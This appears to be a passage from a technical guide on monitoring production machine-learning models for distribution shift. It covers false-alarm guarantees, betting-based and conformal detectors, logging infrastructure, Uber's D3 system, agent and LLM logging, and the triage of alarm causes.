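A monitor with a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 hours has roughly a 15% chance of a false alarm in any week and is almost certain to have one within a year. A betting monitor with $\alpha=5\%$ has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime. A requirement for "a 5% false-alarm rate" should therefore specify whether the 5% applies to a fixed period or to the monitor's whole lifetime.

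If false alarms do little harm, specifying a mean time between them is usually the better choice because it allows faster detection. The example owner might accept 10 unnecessary hours in fallback every six weeks. A lifetime limit suits an alarm that triggers something expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a medical model. The limit covers only the first alarm, so if the team restarts the monitor after each one, every restart brings a new false-alarm probability of up to $\alpha$.

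Gamblers can provide either guarantee. In the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a new gambler starts with £1 at every observation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches $c$. The mean time to a false alarm is then at least $c$ observations. If the gamblers instead share a single £1, the lifetime limit still holds.

### Betting on losses and on ranks

Timans and colleagues apply betting directly to a model's risk. Let $z_t$ be the loss on case $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ the highest acceptable risk. The gambler stakes an amount set by $\lambda_t$, chosen from earlier losses only:

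$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

As long as the expected loss given the past never exceeds $\epsilon$, the chance of an alarm is at most the chosen limit. Nothing else about the data has to stay fixed, so the inputs may shift and successive cases may depend on one another. The test concerns the risk at each moment rather than the average since monitoring began, so an alarm is correct if the risk has exceeded $\epsilon$ for even one hour. If a model's error rate varies over the day, $\epsilon$ must therefore be above the error rate in the worst normal hour.

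The method requires every loss to be reported soon after the decision. If outcomes arrive 6 hours late but in order, the guarantee still holds and the alarm comes 6 hours later. If bad outcomes arrive first, as fraud reports do, the early losses are unrepresentative and the guarantee fails.

Timans and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including labelling satellite images over five simulated years. On the satellite task, it had the shortest delays among the methods with false-alarm control. The team allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm for each monitored setting, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

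*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also avoids alarms about mild covariate shift. It gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the size of the prediction error, and ranks it among the scores of reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets that some ranks will come up more often can't expect to gain. The gambler's wealth over time is called a conformal test martingale, named after conformal prediction, which supplies the ranks.

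When the inputs shift, WATCH uses a classifier to reweight the reference cases, as PAPE does. The gambler then profits only if the relation between inputs and answers has changed, or if the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. On medical-spending data with a harmless covariate shift, the unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not.

Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly WATCH and a sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas detect concept drift, with a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms for both. WATCH's average delay was 116 observations against the other test's 537 on the medical data, 190 against 603 on bicycle rentals, and 173 against 803 on superconductors. WATCH was probably faster partly because it uses the size of each error, while the other test records only whether the answer fell outside a predicted range. When both methods instead had a mean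 time to false alarm of 20,000 observations, the gap narrowed to 102 against 111 on the medical data and disappeared on the bicycle data. The older method's longer delays were therefore due more to the 1% limit than to the method itself.

A 2026 revision corrected the original theorem, under which the weighted ranks were independent for any correctly modelled shift, after Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that a new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. WATCH's covariate-shift test satisfies this assumption automatically, so its experimental results still hold. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier's weights are correct. If they are wrong, a harmless shift can cause an alarm without violating the theorem.

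### Shifts that come after a long quiet period

Betting can be slow to detect a shift in a long-running system, because the gambler loses wealth while labels are normal. Suppose the gambler in the running example makes the same bet on 4,000 normal labels, or 80 hours of data. Wealth shrinks by about 1.9% per label, to around $10^{-33}$ of a pound. After a jump to 9%, it would take about 3,100 labels, or 62 hours, just to get back to £1.

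Practical methods bet less when they aren't winning, but the delay bound that Timans and colleagues derive still grows in proportion to the time before the shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) measured this effect on a conformal method that Shaer and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. That method compares new cases with a fixed reference set, because a growing set would gradually fill with shifted cases and make the shift look normal. It slightly reduces the payoff of every bet to allow for errors in the reference set.

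For a shift of one standard deviation, the monitor's median detection delay was 24 observations when the shift came at the start of monitoring and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. A team that tested such a monitor only with shifts at the start would badly underestimate its delay in production.

Liu and colleagues address this by dividing the initial £1 among many gamblers, one for each possible start time. Each holds cash until its turn, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Later gamblers get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly enough to leave them something to bet. In the running example, the gambler who starts after 4,000 labels has about £0.0000025. Because growth is exponential, this gambler can reach £100 in about 720 labels if it makes the right bet from the start, compared with 3,300 for the constant bet.

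In their experiments with artificial data, the new method detected shifts 2.0 to 4.2 times as fast as the earlier one after 4,000 normal observations. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, with 1,000 reference images, the median delay fell from 245 images to 51. The delay still grew with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable for every monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms, even one that knows both distributions, because the monitor has to get stricter as time passes. CUSUM avoids it by accepting false alarms at a steady rate. The new method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of observations, so a monitor that runs for years would need periodic restarts or an approximation that uses less memory.

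Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, published a month earlier, remove the tax instead. With $n$ reference cases, a new case can fall into any of $n+1$ gaps between them. If nothing has changed, the chance that case $t$ falls into gap $j$ is exactly

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new cases in that gap. A gap that has already caught many cases is probably a wide one, and the formula accounts for this. The gambler can then bet against exact odds.

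This helps most when reference data are scarce. On corrupted images with only 30 reference cases, the method reached an 80% detection rate after 23 observations, while Shaer and colleagues' method needed 3,757. With 1,000 reference cases, in nine artificial settings, it needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations. One of those settings had a shift after about 4,000 observations, so exact odds alone don't solve the late-shift problem. Kuang and Xia's upper bound on the delay grows roughly with the square root of the quiet period, more slowly than linear growth but faster than Liu and colleagues' logarithm. Neither paper tests its method against the other's.

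Both papers monitor a single score that needs no labels, such as the model's uncertainty, so they can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Kuang and Xia's basic version also almost never detected a change in the scores' spread, because it bets that scores have become generally higher or lower. A second version that bets on the spread detected such changes, and splitting the money between the two versions covers both kinds of change.

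The methods rest on different assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes | False-alarm guarantee | Effect of a long quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Independent outcomes and known distributions before and after the shift | Mean time | None on the worst-case delay |
| ADWIN | Independent, bounded values | Chance at each step | A longer window, which helps with small shifts |
| Betting on losses | Bounded losses and prompt, representative labels | Lifetime | Delay bound grows in proportion |
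| WATCH | Prompt labels, correct weights and bag sufficiency | Lifetime or mean time | Not measured separately |
| Restarting gamblers | Independent scores and a representative fixed reference set | Lifetime | Delay grows with the logarithm |
| Exact rank odds | Independent scores and a random fixed reference set | Lifetime | Delay bound grows roughly with the square root |

The owner in the example knows the normal error rate and can specify the smallest harmful one, so CUSUM on a random sample of outcomes is the natural first choice.

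### Why small or slow drift has no guaranteed deadline

No method in the table can guarantee detection of every shift within 8 hours. The example owner gets 400 labels in that time. If the error rate rises from 4% to 4.1%, the expected number of errors rises from 16 to 16.4, and almost any record of errors is about as likely without the shift as with it. For any monitor, the chance of an alarm within $k$ labels after a shift can exceed the chance of a false alarm in $k$ labels by at most $\sqrt{k\,\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or about 5 percentage points here. A monitor that detected this shift 95% of the time would therefore raise a false alarm in at least about 90% of normal 8-hour periods.

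Waiting longer helps only if the original distribution is known precisely. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed reference set limits the power of every monitor whose lifetime false-alarm guarantee holds for all distributions. With 1,000 reference cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in normally distributed data is at most 47%, even if monitoring continues forever. This is because new cases add no information about the original distribution, however many arrive.

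When drift is slow, the shift starts small and keeps growing, so the first hours of data provide almost no evidence of it. If the example model's error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points an hour, a monitor given that slope in advance would need about 61 hours to detect the drift at 50 labels an hour, to a first-order approximation. The response would come about 73 hours after the drift began, when the model would have made 1,300 extra errors, more than the tolerance. If the error rate rose a tenth as fast, detection would take about 280 hours, and the model would make about 1,900 extra errors in that time.

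Whoever sets the detection deadline therefore has to state the smallest jump and the slowest rise it covers, along with the number of labels an hour. For smaller or slower changes, the owner can limit the damage with a scheduled audit, run whether or not an alarm has sounded and large enough to measure the error rate precisely. Telling a 4.5% error rate from a 4% one, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, takes about 17,500 randomly sampled labels, or two weeks' supply at 50 an hour.

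## Building the monitoring infrastructure

CUSUM and the other detectors take a stream of outcomes or scores as input. Much of the work of building a monitor is record-keeping, because in production a decision and its outcome usually come from different systems at different times, and the monitor can match them only if both carry the same identifier.

### The record of one decision

Suppose the example model screens card payments, and a customer pays £420 at 14:03. The system should keep a record at each point the payment passes:

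| Point | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Payment identifier, time of payment, time of arrival, source, schema version | Late data look like a fall in traffic |
| Features | Each value as the model received it, the version of the code that computed it, the age of the source table, any default that replaced a missing value | A missing amount looks like a real £0 |
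| Model | Model version, score, response time | An old model version looks like drift |
| Decision | Version of the rules and threshold, the action, and whether the model, the fallback or a person decided | A new threshold looks like a change in the model |
| Outcome | The right answer, who supplied it, when it arrived, whether the case came from a random audit | Early fraud reports mix with representative labels |

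The system should save feature values at the moment of each decision, because recalculating them later may give different results. For example, the number of payments on a card in the 30 days before a decision may change if some payments are recorded late or corrected afterward.

The record needs both the time an event happened and the time the system received it. The payment time lets a monitor compare fraud reports on payments of the same age, and the team can use arrival times to replay an old period with only the data that had arrived by each hour.

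Faults in matching outcomes to decisions can hide a rise in the error rate. If all of the example model's errors are missed frauds, and a matching fault loses half of the fraud reports, the monitor will count the unmatched payments as correct decisions. A true error rate of 9% will then appear as 4.5%, which is close to normal.

Lineage is the record of where each value came from. For the 30-day payment count, it would include the source table, the job that computed the count and the run that produced this value. Storing all of this with every prediction would be wasteful, so the prediction can include a run identifier that points to the details. An engineer can then trace a strange value to its source.

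The model needs a record of its lineage too. Larsen and Moghaddam propose a model registry that lists each version's owner, last retraining date, acceptance threshold and training data hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data do. They also give each stage of the data pipeline a check, a threshold and an action on failure, such as halting the pipeline when 1% or more of the values are missing.

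Few teams seem to keep all these records. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. Participants mentioned statistics on predictions in six sessions, statistics on the features sent to the model in five, and outcomes in four. Only two groups had graphs of how data flowed through their pipelines, and only one recorded the versions of its decision rules. A practitioner in another group estimated that their team had about a hundred times more rules than models. The counts are rough because a team may record things that nobody mentioned.

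One participant said that the team tracked configuration versions but did not automatically match them with shifts in the data. Including the version in every prediction record makes this matching easy. Suppose the example model's error rate is 4% under one version of the rules and 14% under a new version that handles half the payments. The overall rate is 9%, and splitting it by version identifies the new rules as the likely source of the extra errors.

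Storage costs little for the example model, which would produce about 17.5 gigabytes a year at 2 kilobytes a decision. At Uber's peak of 15 million predictions a second, records of the same size would take up 30 gigabytes every second. A system of that size has to summarise its data as they arrive or keep a random sample. If it samples, it must record the sampling rate so that later estimates are correct.

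### From records to an alert

A reference store holds the data that represent acceptable behaviour, along with their dates, their model version and the evidence that the error rate was acceptable. Each model version needs its own reference predictions because a retrained model may score the same payments differently.

A statistics job turns the records into summaries. It should save counts, such as the number of payments in each bin, because counts can be added together. Twenty-four hourly counts sum to a daily count, and the monitor can calculate PSI for any window from the saved counts without rereading the original records. Medians and p-values can't be combined this way.

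The detector compares the summaries with the reference data and must save its state. If the CUSUM score exists only in memory, a restart resets it to zero and erases hours of evidence.

Alert routing determines who hears about a problem and how urgently. A useful alert includes the size of the change, the groups it affects, the versions in use, the likely start time and the time left before the deadline. One broken feed can trigger dozens of monitors, so the router should combine alerts that share a source. The owner in the example has set aside two hours for a decision, so an alert that nobody acknowledges within, say, 20 minutes should go to the next person on the list.

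Dashboards help people investigate, but they help meet a deadline only if somebody is watching at the time. In five of Leest and colleagues' seven sessions, teams relied on people to notice wrong results informally. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Colleagues may catch mistakes that no statistic would reveal, but they won't notice errors overnight, when they aren't working.

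Every monitor also needs a named owner who sets its thresholds, keeps it up to date and has the authority to respond or knows who does. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers typically write monitoring rules based on their own judgment and often document them only in chat threads or personal notes. Once the engineer leaves, nobody may know why the alarm threshold is a 10% change rather than 20%.

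Ownership is hardest to settle where one team's data feed another team's model. An alert about shared data should reach both teams, because the data team may not know whether a fault matters and the model team may not know what caused the damage it sees. One person should be in charge of handling the alert. Tools can provide much of the rest of the monitoring infrastructure. Feast, an open-source feature store (a system that manages model inputs for training and live use), gained built-in data-quality monitoring in version 0.64.

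### How often the monitor runs

A scheduled job processes the records that have accumulated since its last run. If a shift begins just after the cut-off for one run, the monitor can't detect it until the next. With a wait of $d$ hours for outcomes, an interval of $I$ hours between runs and $p$ hours of processing, the alarm can take as long as

$$T_{\text{alarm}} = d + I + p$$

This is optimistic, because it assumes that the detector recognises the shift in the first run that contains it. In the running example, all outcomes arrive after 6 hours, and the decision and the fallback take another 6:

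| Schedule | Processing time | Longest time to alarm | Longest time to response | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2 hours | 32 hours | 38 hours | 1,900 |
| Every 12 hours | 1 hour | 19 hours | 25 hours | 1,250 |
| Every 6 hours | 30 minutes | 12.5 hours | 18.5 hours | 925 |
| Hourly | 10 minutes | 7.2 hours | 13.2 hours | 660 |
| Continuous | Negligible | 6 hours | 12 hours | 600 |

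The daily job misses the 20-hour deadline and exceeds the limit of 1,000 extra errors. If it starts at midnight, it has outcomes only for decisions made before 6 p.m., so it misses a shift that begins later in the evening. If it finishes at 2 a.m., a shift that began before noon is more than 14 hours old by then, which leaves too little time to respond. The system can meet its deadline only if the shift begins between noon and 6 p.m.

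A daily job can take 24 hours to raise an alarm, even if outcomes and processing are instant, so it cannot guarantee a shorter deadline. For example, it could not enforce Larsen and Moghaddam's rule that a fallback must start within 2 hours once three features have shifted for more than 12 hours. If the 12 hours ended at noon, the fallback would be due by 2 p.m., but the job would not report the shift until 2 a.m.

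A streaming job updates its statistics as each record arrives. It suits a deadline of minutes, but in the example it would save little more than an hour over an hourly job. It is also harder to run. Some records arrive late, for instance from phones that were offline, so the team has to set a cut-off for including them. If each hour's count closes five minutes after the hour ends, it leaves out customers with poor connections. The team should calculate the reference statistics with the same cut-off, or the missing customers will look like drift.

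An hourly job is enough for the example owner and is easy to rerun after a failure. The same system can check the schema of every record, compute error rates each hour and run slower comparisons each week.

### Uber's D3

Uber's *D3* (2023) describes the Dataset Drift Detector, a monitoring system that Uber built in response to faults that left data partly missing. In one incident, an app experiment changed how it logged fares, and a component of the fare disappeared from 10% of sessions in major US cities. A data scientist noticed 45 days later. Uber's review of its 2022 incidents found that partial losses like this took five times as long to detect as failures of the data pipelines or infrastructure. It also found that tests for drift in individual columns could have caught almost half of the incidents.

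D3 works in daily steps:

1. When a dataset joins, a job calculates statistics for its important columns over the past 90 days. These include the percentage of missing values, the mean and several percentiles.
2. Each day, another job adds the latest day's statistics.
3. Prophet, a forecasting model, predicts the range in which each statistic should fall, allowing for trends and seasons.
4. D3 widens that range to reduce false alarms, and alerts the on-call staff if the statistic falls outside it.

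The forecasts replace thresholds that people used to set and adjust by hand. But ninety days of data don't cover a yearly cycle, and a forecast that follows trends may treat slow drift as normal. Users can mark an alert as a real incident so that Prophet ignores those days. If nobody does, the faulty data can influence later limits.

D3 also calculates statistics for each city and each combination of app version and operating system, since faults often begin in one of these groups and may barely change the overall figures.

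The drawback is the large number of tests. A dataset with 50 columns, two statistics for each and 200 cities would need 20,000 tests a day. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, that is 20 false alarms a day from a single dataset. Uber reduces the number of false alarms by using wide limits and switching off alerts for statistics that are hard to predict, but both measures make it easier to miss real faults.

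Uber's engineers merged more than 200 queries per dataset into 8 and cut the average computing cost per dataset from $1.50 to $0.01. Their monitoring system, D3, went on to cover over 300 of the company's most important datasets. If the $0.01 is for one daily run, hourly runs would cost at most about $0.24 a day, still far less than the original $1.50, so computing cost probably wasn't why D3 ran daily. D3 supported only datasets divided by date, and it could wait for late data before processing a day.

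D3 plausibly shortened detection time, because an automatic daily check replaced chance discovery, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The often repeated drop from 45 days to 2, which Uber describes as a more than twentyfold reduction, compares the single fares incident with the average after launch. A fair comparison would need the average before launch. The later average may also rest on few cases, since Uber mentions only "more than 6" production issues detected in its marketplace and fares data.

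Two days is close to the fastest detection this design allows if D3 waits one day for late data. A fault starts on average 12 hours before midnight, so D3 would begin processing the first affected day about 36 hours after the fault starts. The two-day figure measures how quickly D3 found faults in datasets. It doesn't measure how quickly D3 found models making more mistakes, because Uber still listed model quality as a future use.

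Alerts and tests ran through UDQ, a central data-quality platform that Uber says supported over 2,000 critical datasets. Uber's later *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (October 2025) describes Hue, which monitors live models with a streaming job and reveals anomalies "within minutes". Hue tracks missing values, feature drift, and the distribution and calibration of scores, and engineers can break the results down by region or by the service that called the model. The article gives no average detection time or false-alarm rate, so the improvement over a daily job is hard to judge. It also doesn't mention D3, so it is unclear whether Hue replaced D3 or works alongside it.

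### What 94 sources on production monitoring cover

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 academic works and 57 non-academic sources, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. It is narrower than *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, which covered 136 studies, because it includes only work with some connection to real deployment.

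The review divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, inference (the model and its path from input to output), agent workflows, serving infrastructure, and the application or business that uses the results. Inference gets the most attention and serving infrastructure the least. No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. A system without agents has only four layers, though, so some of those eight sources may cover everything a conventional model needs.

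Sources most often monitor operational performance (such as speed, cost and failures), drift in features, safety and drift in predictions. Only two sources monitor concept drift, the fewest for any property. This count somewhat overstates the gap, because the review counts predictive performance separately, and a monitor that compares predictions with true outcomes will detect harmful concept drift even if it isn't described as a concept drift monitor. But many of these monitors don't receive true outcomes in time to make the comparison.

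Automation is strongest in the middle of the process, where software runs most detection techniques and sends the alerts. People still choose the metrics, help set the thresholds and do much of the investigation by hand. Automatic responses mainly block unacceptable output from generative models and retrain conventional ones. The most common complaint, in 31 sources, is difficulty finding the faulty component, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30.

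Evidence that the monitors work is limited. Of the 78 reviewed sources that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live use. The review excluded academic prototypes that never left the laboratory, so they don't explain the lack of evaluations. Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 come from outside the academic press. Some vendors instead publish numbers of customers or predictions, which are evidence of sales rather than timely detection. A team choosing a tool should ask for its detection delay and false-alarm rate on a system like its own, or measure both in a trial.

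### Extra records for language models and agents

A monitor can later compare a fraud model's score with the outcome, but a language model's text may have no single right answer to compare it with. The log therefore needs the full request and response, the version of the developer's standing instructions to the model, the settings that control randomness, and the exact model version. Recording the model version matters most when another company hosts the model and can update it.

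Many such systems look up documents before they answer. Naveed and colleagues recommend monitoring the search and the answer separately, because a poor answer may come from missing documents or from a model that misused good ones. The log should record which documents the system retrieved, and their versions, so that an engineer can tell which happened.

An agent takes several steps and uses tools such as databases or payment services. Its final answer can look correct even though it called a tool with invalid arguments, kept repeating the same steps or did something unsafe along the way. The log needs to record every tool call with its arguments and result, the order of the steps, the time and cost of each, and any step that a safety filter blocked. Every entry for a task should have the same identifier. Rerunning the task can't replace the log, because an agent may give a different result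 each time (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes identifiers for agents as immature and not yet standardised, which makes it hard to follow an agent from one organisation's systems into another's. Developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information.

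Teams often use a second language model to grade the answers, and that grader can drift too. If a new version grades more strictly, the measured share of bad answers may rise from 4% to 9% even though the answers are no worse. Teams should record the grader's version and instructions with each grade, and should run every new grader on a fixed set of old answers before relying on it.

### When the monitor itself fails

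Missing data can make a failing system look healthy. If the application made 1,000 decisions in an hour and the log contains 900, the missing 100 may all come from the faulty server. The monitor should compare these two counts before calculating anything else. It should also count decisions with no matching outcome, since a fall in reported errors may only mean reports have stopped arriving. A check for fresh data would miss both problems because most records still arrive.

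References and thresholds go out of date when the system changes. Naveed and colleagues recommend that teams review the monitors that depend on a model, pipeline, tool or policy whenever they update it. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the review a condition of release, so that a new model can't go live with its predecessor's reference predictions.

Ignored alerts are harder to fix, because ignoring them may be reasonable. If there are two harmful shifts a year and five false alarms a day, as in the earlier example of 100 features, only about one alert in 900 is real. No one will investigate the 900th alert as carefully as the first. A participant in Leest and colleagues' sessions had found that combining signals gave much cleaner alerts. The participant's team acted only when several signals changed together, such as missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions.

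This works well for broken data, but it would suppress the warning when the relation between inputs and answers changes but the inputs don't. A monitor of true errors should therefore be able to raise an urgent alert on its own, while a shift in a single feature can go on a list for the next working day. The owner should record what people did about each alert, and change or remove monitors whose alerts never lead to action.

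Privacy limits what a team may log. Rao and colleagues warn that activity logs can contain personal data, and that timestamps and activity details may identify a person even without a name. A team can often monitor input distributions from hourly counts and delete the raw values early. Checking error rates for each group is harder because it may require sensitive data such as age or ethnicity. Sending logs to an outside monitoring service can also breach a firm's privacy rules.

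If the example owner deletes all payment records after 30 days, a fraud report that arrives on day 90 cannot be matched to a payment. The owner could instead delete most of the features after 30 days but keep the identifier, score, decision and version numbers for as long as outcomes continue to arrive, which for card fraud may be 120 days or more. Those fields are enough to measure the error rate, but not to explain an error discovered after the features are deleted.

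## Finding the cause of an alarm

The same alarm can require different responses, depending on its cause. In their survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues imagine a web shop whose logs suddenly show fewer page visits by younger customers. If the shop is running a campaign aimed at older customers, the team can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of the logs, the team has to repair the pipeline, and retraining would make things worse.

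A model retrained on faulty data learns the fault. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen at Meta. If sound doesn't work in the newest release of the Facebook app, features such as "sound muted" are wrong for everyone who has updated. A ranking model retrained on these data adapts to them, and its performance falls again once engineers repair the sound. Testing on held-out cases doesn't prevent this, because those cases probably contain the same fault. Meta retrains models every few hours or days, and repairs often take longer. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes a Google outage in which failed data requests returned the error code −1. That was a valid value for the feature, so nothing looked wrong, and the codes eventually became training data.

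Repairing a pipeline, on the other hand, does nothing about fraudsters who have changed their methods.

A data fault can also look like concept drift. Suppose a company has 100 inactive customers, of whom 60 will leave, and 900 active ones, of whom 45 will leave. The join that matches customers to their activity records then fails, setting the recorded activity of half the active customers to zero. The share of customers recorded as inactive who leave falls from 60% to 15%, although no customer's behaviour has changed.

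### A triage order

The owner of the example model has two hours to choose a response. It makes sense to begin with checks that take minutes and to leave concept drift until last, because an undiscovered fault can imitate it:

1. Check the monitor. Confirm that the log is complete and that nobody has changed the reference data, the threshold or the way reviewers label cases. If the monitor is at fault, the model may be fine.
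2. Check data integrity. Look for missing values, failed joins, stale tables and changed units. The response is to repair the data and keep the affected records out of training.
3. Check recent releases. List every change to the model, features, decision rules and upstream software since shortly before the likely onset, and compare error rates by version. The usual response is to roll back.
4. Check the population. If each group's error rate is steady but the harder groups have grown, the mix of cases explains the rise. Retraining with more cases from those groups may help.
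5. Suspect concept drift. If similar cases now produce more errors and the other checks found nothing, the model probably needs new labelled data.

Recent releases are worth checking early. According to slides by Google engineers for a USENIX conference in 2021, outages of machine-learning systems usually have ordinary causes, such as badly validated rollouts, overload and unexpected interactions between systems. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist that starts with changes in technology, including software updates that change a variable's definition, and then covers changes in patients and in behaviour.

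Finding an abnormal feature isn't enough to identify the cause of an alarm. Shankar and colleagues describe a model at Meta whose performance had dropped for several days without anyone finding the cause. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one abnormal statistic. The team then used a tool that groups correlated features, and the feature names in the most abnormal group pointed to a sound-related bug.

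A quick calculation shows whether a fault is large enough to explain a rise in errors. If a fault affects 20% of the example model's decisions, the error rate on those decisions must be 29% to explain the whole rise in the model's overall error rate from 4% to 9%. If the error rate on the affected decisions is only 10%, the fault accounts for 1.2 of the five percentage points, and the team should keep looking for other causes.

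### Causal system maps

A causal system map is a diagram of what influences what, inside the software and in the world that supplies its data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of view. The first shows only the output of each major subsystem, such as features, predictions and decisions. The second shows the steps within a subsystem and the conditions that affect them, such as the model version or the age of a table. The third shows outside causes, such as customers' age influencing their activity.

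Each variable $X_j$ has a mechanism $P(X_j\mid PA_j)$, where $PA_j$ are its direct causes. If a variable's distribution shifts, its mechanism or the distribution of its causes has changed. One way to attribute the shift to individual mechanisms is to replace the reference mechanisms with the current ones, one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effect of each replacement. This average is the mechanism's Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

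Suppose the average payment in the running example falls from £70 to £45. Half the payments used to come from the website, averaging £100, and half from the app, averaging £40. Now only a quarter come from the website, and they average £60. Changing only the mix would lower the overall average to £55, and changing only the website amounts would lower it to £50. The Shapley values are

$$\text{mix: }\tfrac12\big[(55-70)+(45-50)\big]=-10,\qquad \text{amounts: }\tfrac12\big[(50-70)+(45-55)\big]=-15$$

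The change in amounts is responsible for £15 of the £25 fall, so the team should look there first. With a full map, the search has three stages:

1. Find the subsystem whose output best explains the shift, and alert the team that runs it.
2. Open the view of that subsystem. If most of the responsibility falls on a condition such as parsing errors, the team has its cause. If it falls on an intermediate result, the team knows which component to investigate by hand.
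3. If the shift was already present in the pipeline's first input, test whether a known outside cause explains it. If none does, the cause remains undetermined, and an internal fault is still possible.

The method needs a causal graph and records that connect each decision to its source data. Most lineage tools track whole tables or columns, so few teams could supply those records. As a fallback, Leest and colleagues suggest monitoring summary statistics at each point, which is more realistic but gives coarser answers.

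An incorrect graph is a further risk. The results may still be reasonable, but they can attribute the change to more mechanisms than necessary. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in performance, also assumes a known graph. Software can try to infer the graph from data, but only under strict assumptions, and it may return several graphs that fit equally well.

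*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) suggests that these maps can reduce unnecessary retraining. This is plausible but untested, since the 2025 proposal contains no experiments. Related evidence suggests that software can locate a fault more easily than explain it. In *TRACE* (2026), Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues injected faults into 1,918 simulated records of household tasks. Their models scored about 0.70 out of 1 at identifying the affected layer of the system and 0.49 at identifying the mechanism.

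### Counterfactual model testing

A team that suspects several causes also needs to know how much damage each one does. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for this. The method separates changes in the population from changes in how the pipeline records it.

Existing methods usually assume one or the other. Reweighting, which PAPE uses, assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches current records to reference records and borrows their labels, on the assumption that only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues used both to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

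| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred, assuming that nothing had happened gave a better estimate than either method. The new method combines the two approaches:

1. Record how each processing step behaved, for example whether a join succeeded or how old a table was.
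2. Compare these records with those from the reference period to find what changed.
3. Reproduce each fault on labelled reference data. If age is now missing in 60% of cases, delete it at that rate and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
4. Reweight the reference cases to match the current population, using only variables that the faults haven't affected.
5. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the known labels. This gives an estimate of current performance.
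6. Undo one fault, leave everything else as it is, and run the model again.

If $V$ is performance, $G_E$ the current population and $M_E$ the current state of the pipeline, the gain from repairing fault $j$ is

$$\tau_j=V(G_E,\,M_E\text{ with }j\text{ repaired})-V(G_E,\,M_E)$$

Suppose a failed join and a new mix of customers together raise the example model's error rate on the reference data from 4% to 8%. Repairing the join lowers the rate to 4.5%, which should prevent 35 errors an hour. If an audit finds that the true rate is 9%, something else accounts for the extra percentage point.

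Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 public data sets with six kinds of simulated fault: missing fields, failed joins, stale tables, delayed events, changed mappings and partly released updates. With missing data in the subscriber set, the accuracy estimate was off by 13.5 percentage points when they assumed no change, 4.9 with reweighting and 3.0 with the combined method. The combined method was usually the best, but on loan defaults with missing data, its F1 estimate was slightly worse than the estimate that assumed no change.

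A simulated 12-week deployment, in which labels arrived after 37 days, shows why repair gains are useful. In week 6, a join failed for a large share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 9, the method identified the most valuable repair, which was to correct the currency units. Without reweighting, the same test suggested that this repair would do slight harm. In week 12, refreshing a stale table would have lowered the F1 score.

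The method missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. It can't reproduce concept drift, because it keeps the old relation between inputs and outcomes. It also leaves out any fault that the team hasn't recorded. In tests with four simultaneous faults, the estimates improved as the researchers included more of the faults. They didn't test the method on a live system or examine what happens when a team identifies the wrong fault.

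### Finding who is affected, and how

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present SHIFT, which searches for subgroups whose performance has fallen. The user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of performance that matter. For a subgroup $A$, SHIFT splits the change in expected loss into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E_1[Z_0\mid A]-E_0[Z_0\mid A]}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{E_1[Z_1-Z_0\mid A]}_{\text{changed relation to outcomes}}$$

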